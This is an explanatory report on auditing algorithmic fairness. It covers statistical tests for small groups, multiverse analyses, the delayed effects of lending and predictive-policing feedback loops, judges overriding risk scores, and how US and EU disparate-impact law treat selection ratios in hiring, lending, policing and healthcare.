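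Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. A fixed limit, such as flagging every gap above 10 points, makes this worse because small groups will often cross it by chance. It also misses a real gap of 8 points in a large group.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adapt to group size. For large groups, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. A result above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A 10-point gap between the hospital's group of 25 and its group of 2,500 gives about 1.2, which is inconclusive. If the smaller group had 400 sick patients instead of 25, the same gap would give about 4.6.

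The Wald test is unreliable in very small groups. If a tool misses none of five sick patients, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the auditor knew the true miss rate exactly. For these groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible rates and updates it using the data. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the 95% range after five patients with no misses is about 0.4% to 46%.

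The approach also gives the smallest gap an audit could detect. In the hospital's group of 25, a measured gap under about 16 points would not count as evidence of unfairness. Ferrara calls the region where the data can't reject fairness a "no-power zone". An auditor should call a result in this zone inconclusive, since an institution could otherwise pass an audit by collecting very little data. Combining several years of records can help, provided the system and the patients haven't changed much.

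### Dividing the data

Researchers usually train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Friedler and colleagues randomly split each of their five datasets ten times, using two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. The fairness of a single method varied widely between splits, and no method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. Some of this variation is sampling error. Their smallest dataset covers 118 firefighters, so each test on it used only about 39 people.

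*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on COMPAS data had very different error rates for each group. Combining the predictions of many models averaged out most of this variation, leaving a gap in false positive rates of 1.8 to 3 percentage points, with high accuracy. Much of the unfairness in earlier experiments may therefore have come from picking a few models by chance. But an institution that uses a single model still exposes people to that model's gap. The finding is about newly trained models, so it doesn't contradict ProPublica's analysis of the scores defendants received.

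Another weakness of a random split, according to *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025), is that the test data can share the bias of the training data. The paper instead chooses test cases using propensity score matching, which pairs people from different groups who have similar recorded characteristics. An auditor may need both kinds of test, because the matched test shows how the model treats similar people and the random sample shows how it performs on the population in the data.

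*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that change how a model is trained, proposes a standard way to prepare and split data. Using one procedure makes the methods easier to compare, but readers can't tell from the results whether another reasonable procedure would change the ranking.

### Running many versions of one analysis

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) predicted which low-income Americans under 65 had public health insurance and compared results by race. They varied nine design choices together, including the inputs, the type of model, the threshold and the method of splitting the data, which gave 61,440 versions. They call this a multiverse analysis, a method they adapted from psychology.

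Each version's score was the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. A score of 0 means the groups have equal rates, and 1 is the largest possible gap. The scores covered this whole range and had little relationship with accuracy.

The way the researchers split the data explained about 38% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the threshold, the second-largest effect, explained another 31%. Selecting people by a 10% cutoff gave the worst average fairness when the researchers balanced the split by insurance status, but the best average when they split the data any other way. Testing one choice at a time would have missed this interaction. Leaving out race or sex explained less than 1% of the variation by itself.

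The researchers then kept each model fixed and changed only how they evaluated it. They could merge or separate racial groups, include or exclude small ones, and use the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. This gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect score of zero under another, so a dishonest developer could publish only the zero.

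These figures probably overstate the uncertainty in an ordinary audit. When the researchers kept racial groups separate, the score was the largest gap between any two of nine categories, and the smallest category made up about 0.01% of the data. If a category has only one insured person in the test data, its true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%. Many of the extreme scores may therefore reflect a handful of people. Simson and colleagues also studied only one task and don't claim that the same choices would matter most elsewhere.

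### Reporting a range

Before running many versions of an analysis, researchers should rule out those that contain errors. Treating detention as a benefit, or following rearrested people under a different rule from everyone else, gives a wrong answer in any setting. So does dropping small groups and then presenting the result as if it covered everyone. Including such versions would only widen the range of findings with invalid results.

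Some other choices follow from an institution's aims. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial tool that stops counting missed court dates after a set time. An old bankruptcy might still help predict default, but lenders ignore it because people should eventually get a fresh start. An analyst should keep a choice like this fixed in the main result and explain why. Showing how much accuracy the choice loses can still be useful.

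The remaining choices, such as whether to group ages into bands or which random split to use, are the ones to vary, because each has several reasonable options and no strong reason to prefer one. Suppose a lender varies them and finds in every version that it refuses creditworthy people in group A more often than those in group B, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The direction of the gap is then fairly secure, although its size isn't. If the results instead range from a 3-point gap against group B to a 6-point gap against group A, the audit hasn't established which group is worse off.

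A range like this is different from a confidence interval. Adding ten nearly identical versions would make the results look more consistent without providing new evidence, and each version still has its own sampling error. An analyst should therefore list the versions and give a confidence interval for each important group.

Testing how these choices affect a fairness finding need not take much computation. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their versions identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set, and evaluating one finished model in several ways requires no retraining. They advise publishing all the results and warn against searching for the version with the best score.

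Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated clearly at the outset. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. A lender that finds a gap in one of 28 evaluations has found something to investigate. It could then run a confirmatory test by fixing the method in advance and applying it to next year's applicants.

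## What happens after the prediction is acted on?

A fairness audit usually examines decisions before anyone knows how they affected people. Approving equal shares of two groups could help both if those approved receive a treatment that does no harm, but it could hurt one of the groups if they receive a loan. Decisions can also change the records an institution uses to make its next predictions.

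### Loans and later credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model how lending changes credit scores. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, while a refusal leaves the score unchanged. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change from a loan is

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

A borrower gains points on average only if *p*, the chance of repaying, is above 2/3. A borrower with a 90% chance gains an average of 52.5 points, and one with a 40% chance loses an average of 60.

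If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 4/5. That threshold is higher than the 2/3 above which a borrower's score should rise on average, so a bank that maximises profit lends only to people whose scores should rise. A fairness criterion can lead the bank to lend to people whose scores should fall on average.

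Suppose a group has 1,000 applicants: 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance, 200 have a 60% chance and 400 have a 40% chance. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group approved | Chance of repaying for the last people approved | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | +9.0 |
| 75% | 40% | 0 |
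| 80% | 40% | −3.0 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank would approve 20% of this group. Now suppose it has to satisfy demographic parity, which any approval rate does if it is the same for this group and a more creditworthy one. A shared rate of 40% helps the first group. At 60%, its average score still improves, but by less than it would without the rule. At 75% the average stays the same, and above that it falls.

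The bank also has some choice over the shared rate, and it loses least by staying close to the rate that suits the larger group. A small disadvantaged group therefore faces the greatest risk of too much lending. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, can also cause a decline. In other cases, equal opportunity leads the bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. Neither criterion is always better for that group.

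Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average. The scores and defaults were real, but the changes in average score are modelled, because the study assumed that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting.

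In the model, there is also a reason to favour fairness criteria when a bank underestimates how often a group repays. The bank then lends that group too little, so a rule that raises the approval rate is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the approval rate that raises the group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the table, that rate is 40%. This helps the group more directly, but it works only if the bank can predict how loans affect scores.

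### When fairer decisions also help the institution

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to examine whether fairer lending can later benefit the bank too. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying brings an expected profit of zero. If repaying raises that borrower's chance to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If the borrower defaults, the bank can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Today's loan is therefore worth an extra 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 to the bank, provided the borrower returns to the same bank.

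If marginal applicants become more valuable to the bank after a loan, the bank can gain by lending slightly below its break-even point. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in this case, if fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, a policy that gives fairness very little weight can be improved on. Some fairer policy would later leave the bank or the applicants better off and neither worse off. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the bank may also refuse more people from the advantaged group, so it gains overall only if lending more to the worse-off group brings in more than those refusals lose.

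An institution can gain without making people better off. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a bank can benefit from defaults if it judges itself by the accuracy of its predictions. A borrower near the break-even point is hard to classify, but becomes easier to classify after a default lowers their score. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested their results on US credit data, again with assumed score changes.

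The medical example assumes that a failed treatment leaves the patient's condition unchanged, while refusing treatment lets it get worse. Under those assumptions, raising one group's treatment rate to match another's can't cause the decline that too much lending can. A treatment with serious side effects would be more like a loan, since it could leave the patient worse off.

### Patrols that generate their own records

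Police discover crimes mostly where they patrol, so a tool that sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes also affects where the next crimes are recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day, an officer goes to the area that matches the colour of a randomly drawn ball. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

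If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and the starting number of balls of each colour. If the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, a police force that allocated patrols in proportion to crime would send about 48% to the first area and 52% to the second, but in the model the second area's share approaches 100%.

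An audit could easily miss this. Once nearly all patrols go to one area, nearly all discovered crimes come from there too, so the tool's predictions match the records.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before the tool learns from them. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in both areas, but 90% of patrols go to the first. Over 1,000 days, officers discover 90 crimes there and 10 in the second area. The correction discards each record with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols, which removes 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's. This leaves nine records from each area, matching their equal crime rates.

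In this model, residents' crime reports don't depend on patrols. These reports weaken the feedback but don't eliminate it, and the correction applies only to crimes that officers discover.

The researchers simulated drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the two areas with the most recorded crime. Estimates of drug use implied that the top area should get 56.7% of the patrols split between them. When the urn model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it sent every patrol to the top area. With the correction, it settled close to the split implied by the estimates. They also tested PredPol, a commercial policing tool, in simulation. Its predictions varied widely between runs, but with the correction they stayed around the implied split.

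This evidence comes from theory and simulation, not from observing a police force that used the tool or the correction. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go, and that residents' reports are equally accurate. They acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, which might make their correction fail. A good field test would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

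### Judges who depart from the score

In most US courts that use risk scores, a judge makes the final decision. Selbst and colleagues point out that a tool's fairness guarantee may not hold if judges follow its recommendations only some of the time. The guarantee can fail even if judges treat both groups alike. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people who would not be rearrested, and a tool recommends detaining 200 of them in each group. Judges detain those 200, but in both groups they also override 10% of the release recommendations for low-risk people and 40% of those for moderate-risk people. If one group has more moderate-risk people among the 800 recommended for release, more of its members will be detained.

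| People who would not be rearrested | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 200 | 200 |
| Low risk, tool recommends release | 600 | 300 |
| Moderate risk, tool recommends release | 200 | 500 |
| Judges detain | 340 | 430 |
| Tool's false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate after judges decide | 34% | 43% |

The tool has equal false positive rates, but the court's decisions have a gap of 9 percentage points. If judges overrode 50% of the moderate-risk recommendations in group B, the gap would grow to 14 points.

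Kentucky provides evidence of how judges respond to predictions. In June 2011, a state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum defendants must pay to leave jail before trial. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that 90% of cases were low or moderate risk in the months before the law, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level before the law, and Kentucky calculated it the same way afterward, so an audit of the scores would have found no change. Albright compared cases just below the high-risk cutoff with cases just above it, before and after the law. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright estimates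 that the recommendations alone increased decisions not to set money bail by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff. A likely reason is that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if they had followed official advice.

More than half of the reform's initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. These results are compatible with Albright's finding, which covers bail decisions only from 2011 to 2013.

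Judges may also respond differently to the same risk level depending on the defendant's race. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes 2019 research in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a release recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, suggests that the algorithm may be correct and that the overrides introduce the bias. The overrides are themselves a problem, but they don't show that the score is accurate, especially if its label is rearrest.

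Judges sometimes have good reason to depart from a score. A judge might know that a defendant has just entered treatment, or might choose to be lenient with a young person whom the tool rates as high risk partly because of age. But *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), an interview study of judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges also used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from their institutions. A court can check for unequal treatment by comparing how often judges follow the recommendation for each group at the same risk level. This doesn't require knowing what detained people would have done if released.

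Detention can also raise a person's later scores. McKay notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. The form Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 added one point for lacking a means of support and two for having a previous misdemeanour conviction. A defendant with 11 points who lost a job and received a first misdemeanour conviction could therefore score 14 the next time, which would move them from moderate to high risk. The form doesn't show how often this happened.

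### Comparing benefit instead of risk

In healthcare and hiring, being flagged by an algorithm helps someone only if it leads to effective care or a job. Suppose a hospital's tool flags 60 of the 100 sick patients in each of two groups, so its false negative rates are equal. Of the flagged patients, 50 in the first group attend their appointments, but only 30 in the second do. If treatment works for half of those who attend, it helps 25 people in the first group and 15 in the second. An employer could likewise shortlist equal shares of the suitable applicants from two groups, then hire fewer from one because of biased interviews.

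The people at highest risk aren't always the people an intervention can help. Suppose each of two groups has 200 patients, of whom 100 would return to hospital without extra help. A programme selects 60 of those 100 in each group, so recall is equal at 60%. But the programme could prevent a return for only 40 patients in each group. It selects 30 of them in group A and 16 in group B, so recall among patients the programme can help is 75% in group A and 40% in group B. This could happen if the highest-risk patients in group B are too ill for the programme to help.

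Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, recommend this kind of comparison, but explain that nobody can calculate it directly, because a hospital can't see what happens to the same patient both with and without help. Even a randomised trial leaves some doubt. If 60% of patients return without the programme and 40% return with it, the programme may have helped 20 in every 100 and harmed none, or helped 30 and harmed 10.

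If the programme never harms anyone, the share of people who would benefit and are selected is

(share selected × average effect among those selected) / average effect in the whole group.

In the example, the programme selects 30% of each group, and it would prevent a return for 20% of each group if everyone took part. Among those selected, it prevents a return for 50% in group A and 26.7% in group B. By the formula, the programme selects 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.20 = 75% of the patients it could help in group A and 0.30 × 0.267 / 0.20 = 40% in group B. The formula gives these shares without identifying which patients benefited.

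Kallus and Zhou demonstrate their method on data from a French field experiment in job training. It is fairly safe to assume that training never leaves anyone without a job they would otherwise have had, but it would be wrong to assume that loans never do harm, because some borrowers would be better off without one. When harm is possible, Kallus and Zhou calculate a range for each group instead of a single figure, and the range widens as the possible harm increases.

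The mental health outreach trial in Johnson County supported comparing people by risk, but an audit of benefit there would also need to estimate the programme's effect on each racial group. Programmes with too few places have a good opportunity to collect this evidence by offering some places at random and comparing the people who receive help with those who don't.

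## How does the law read the same number in different sectors?

Lawyers usually begin a discrimination case with a selection ratio instead of an error rate, partly because they can count who got an interview without knowing who would have done the job well. In the running table, if a flag means an interview, B's interview rate is 0.50 times A's (30% against 60%). If a flag means refusal of a loan, A's approval rate is 0.57 times B's (40% against 70%).

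Either number could support a claim of disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even without proof of intent. The theory's legal status in the United States now varies by sector. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and agencies have been rewriting their rules since. An agency can change its own regulations but can't repeal a statute, so the ratio still supports a claim most strongly in sectors where Congress wrote the theory into law.

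| Sector | Ratio in the running table | Federal position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.50, against B | The statute recognises disparate impact, but the federal agency has closed its investigations | 1991 (statute), September 2025 (closures) |
| Most consumer loans | 0.57, against A | The regulation covers only intentional discrimination | 21 July 2026 |
| Mortgages | 0.57, against A | The Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims | 2015 (Supreme Court ruling) |
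| Policing and courts | 0.57, against A | The Justice Department holds the bodies it funds liable only for intentional discrimination | 10 December 2025 |
| Healthcare | 0.50, against B | Hospitals must look for decision tools that use race and similar traits as inputs | 1 May 2025 |

### Hiring and the four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also covers neutral practices with discriminatory effects.

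In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. If group A's rate is 60%, group B's would have to be at least 48%, which means 480 interviews instead of 300.

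The agencies explained in 1979 that this was a rule of thumb for spotting serious gaps, not a legal definition. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it involves very few people. An employer that interviewed 6 of 10 people from group A and 3 of 10 from group B would also have a ratio of 0.50, but the 30-point gap would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. With 1,000 people in each group and the same interview rates, the gap would be about 14 times its standard error.

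Even a large, statistically secure gap only begins a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's own legal advisers, describes the three steps that have applied since Congress amended Title VII in 1991:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
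3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

In the running example, the employer could defend its tool as job-related by pointing out that 60% of the people it flagged would do well, compared with 35% of unflagged people in group A and 17% in group B. This defence depends on how well the label measures job performance, since a tool that predicts managers' biased ratings would also look job-related.

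The applicant might then propose a tool that makes errors in group A at group B's rates. It would interview about 39% of group A, which would raise the ratio to 0.78, still just short of four-fifths (0.8). In group A, it would avoid about 154 wasted interviews but miss 60 more people who would do well. Whether that is "equally effective" depends on how the employer weighs a wasted interview against a missed good worker.

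Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The separate cutoffs that reliably reduced gaps in the Los Angeles and Johnson County programmes would probably be illegal in a hiring screen.

A good ratio at the end of the process also does not excuse a bad one at the start. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the test challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals as well as groups.

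### A narrower reading of Title VII

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, disparate impact can lawfully serve only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It would tighten each of the three steps:

- **Cause.** The applicant must show that the practice itself caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
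- **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- **Alternatives.** The applicant's alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the applicant loses.

On this reading, a plaintiff would rarely win a case with a ratio of 0.50. The employer could argue that about 9 of the 30 points come from the groups' different base rates rather than the tool. The employer's evidence that the tool predicts performance would easily meet the relaxed standard of necessity, and an alternative that misses 60 more good workers would fail.

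The opinion does not fit easily with *Griggs*, where the Court found it unlawful to require a high school education and an aptitude test. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the risk of intentional discrimination there was serious. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes the outcome in *Griggs* easier to explain, but the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent would not make the requirements lawful.

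Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change the law. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove disparate impact from Title VII, and applicants can still sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that relied on the opinion could lose in a court that follows the older cases.

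Federal enforcement has changed much more than the statute. On 15 September 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Workers whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue on their own, and one sued the EEOC in October over the closure. The agency also cut many of the statisticians and economists it would need to investigate a hiring algorithm. Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (8 October 2026) that the commission had voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories.

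The EEOC plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines next. Its regulatory agenda projected a final withdrawal in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are only aspirational. The White House was reviewing the withdrawal in October 2026, a step that Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes. Withdrawal would end the EEOC's use of the four-fifths rule but would not bind the other agencies that adopted it. The Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

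Withdrawing the guidelines could leave some employers worse off. The guidelines describe how to prove that a test is job-related, and courts have long accepted that method. Without them, an employer with a ratio of 0.50 would still face lawsuits but would have no official method of defence. The National Law Review leaves open whether judges will keep using the old standards, and advises employers to keep their validation records. The EEOC plans a separate proposal to end the duty to keep selection records by race and sex, which are needed to calculate any selection ratio. In June 2026, however, DirectEmployers (2026) reported that the White House had approved the existing record-keeping until June 2029.

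State law is moving the other way. According to the Daily Report, several states, including California and New Jersey, have enacted or proposed laws requiring tests of hiring software for discriminatory outcomes. Some jurisdictions expressly ban AI hiring tools that have a disparate impact unless the employer can show business necessity. A national employer may therefore need to calculate the ratio for its applicants in one state even if no federal agency ever asks for it.

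### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. From 1977, that regulation recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a lender whose neutral policy fell more heavily on a protected group had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026.

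The CFPB's main argument is that the credit law, unlike some other discrimination laws, contains no language that provides for disparate-impact liability, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* reports. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) adds that the CFPB relies on Supreme Court case law, under which disparate-impact claims aren't automatically available under every discrimination statute. When the Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on the act's ban on making housing "otherwise unavailable", a phrase about results, and the credit law has no similar phrase.

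Opponents of the rule cite the 1977 regulation, which stated that Congress had intended an effects test. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that Congress, courts and regulators consistently accepted this for 50 years. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but it adopted the rule as proposed. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Since 2024, federal judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency, so a court could restore the effects test without waiting for the CFPB.

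Suppose the bank in the running example makes car loans. Under the new rule, a ratio of 0.57 doesn't violate Regulation B, although it could still help prove intent. Cooley notes that the rule still forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to disadvantage a group. A lender that chose postcodes because they track race would break the rule, while one that chose them because they predict default probably would not, even if both produced the same ratio.

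If the bank makes mortgages, the 0.57 ratio can still support a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, as long as the applicant can trace the gap to a particular policy. Mortgage lenders also have to record applicants' race, which other consumer lenders generally can't ask about. For car loans, the 40% and 70% approval rates would therefore be estimates, typically made by inferring race from names and addresses.

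State law may also apply to the car loan. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college.

### Policing and the courts

If the court in the running example detains everyone it flags, A's ratio is 0.57, the same as at the bank. Many police forces and courts receive federal money, which brings them under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department's Title VI regulation barred recipients from using methods that had a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose, until the department removed that ban on 10 December 2025. The department also said it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims against the bodies it funds.

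The ban had always had a weaker legal basis than the one in hiring. Congress never added disparate impact to Title VI, and in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court treated it as settled that the statute covers only intentional discrimination. The Court also held that private individuals could not sue to enforce the regulation. A job applicant can still sue over a ratio of 0.50 when the EEOC declines to act. But a defendant had to rely on the federal government to act on a ratio of 0.57, and the Justice Department has now ruled that out.

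A disparity in outcomes violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection only if there was a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), where Black applicants to the police in Washington, DC, had failed a written test at about four times the rate of white applicants. A few states go further, including Illinois, where a 2003 law lets people sue state and local government over practices with a discriminatory effect.

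### Healthcare

If the hospital in the running example offers extra care to the patients it flags, B's ratio is 0.50, as it was for interviews. Federal health regulators have no four-fifths rule, and the main duty they impose on users of prediction tools isn't triggered by a ratio. A 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since 1 May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi set aside the regulation's gender identity provisions, but that ruling did not concern race.

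Searching for tools that use inputs such as race can miss the ones that do the most harm. It would not have found the algorithm that used medical cost as a proxy for need, because that algorithm didn't include race, although the general ban on discrimination could still apply. The search would flag a diabetes model that uses race to make its estimates more accurate. The hospital would then have to justify the model or reduce its risks, but would not automatically have to remove race.

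### Indirect discrimination and the AI Act in Europe

The European Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. For ethnic origin, a directive from 2000 applies this test to jobs, healthcare and services offered to the public. The employer, the bank and the hospital in the running example therefore face roughly the same test, but policing mostly falls outside the directive.

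Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the European case law and found no fixed threshold. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap must be and which statistics to accept. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice examined a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that the gap was large enough, but added that a smaller one could be enough if it lasted a long time.

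Wachter and colleagues conclude that developers can't build this kind of judgement into software. The researchers propose that developers give judges a consistent statistic to start from. It would compare the groups' shares of favourable and unfavourable decisions among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as applicants for the same job. A court would still decide whether the gap is unlawful. With a ratio of 0.50 or 0.57, an institution would probably have to justify its tool.

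The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has measured a gap. Its high-risk category covers systems that select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public healthcare, and some systems used by police and courts. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, but the Act sets no minimum selection ratio.

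Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so institutions need to check which date applies. The Act's ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime has applied since 2 February 2025.

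### Using 0.8 as a general fairness test

Many software toolkits calculate a selection ratio, label it "disparate impact" and treat anything above 0.8 as fair. In *The Four-Fifths Rule is Not Disparate Impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object that computer scientists took one rule of thumb from US employment law, dropped the legal process around it and applied it to settings such as lending where it had no authority.

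The running example supports this criticism. A toolkit would fail the employer at 0.50 and the bank at 0.57 without checking whether the tool under review predicts anything relevant or whether a better one exists. It would pass an employer at 0.85 even if an applicant had a strong case because the sample was large and the test served no purpose. It could also recommend separate cutoffs for each group, which might raise the ratio above 0.8 but violate the law.

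Employers could still reasonably use 0.8 to decide which of many selection procedures to examine first, which is close to the rule's original purpose. In other sectors, 0.8 is a borrowed convention, and an auditor who uses it should defend it on its merits.

### The argument over disparate-impact liability

Opponents mainly worry that disparate-impact theory pushes institutions to discriminate. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams on which white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful racial discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so employers are always under pressure to watch their racial totals and adjust them.

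Opponents also object to the work and expense of proving that a practice is lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document under the 1978 guidelines when it validates a test by showing that it predicts job performance. The Department of Justice adds that an institution may not know about a disparity until it pays for an investigation.

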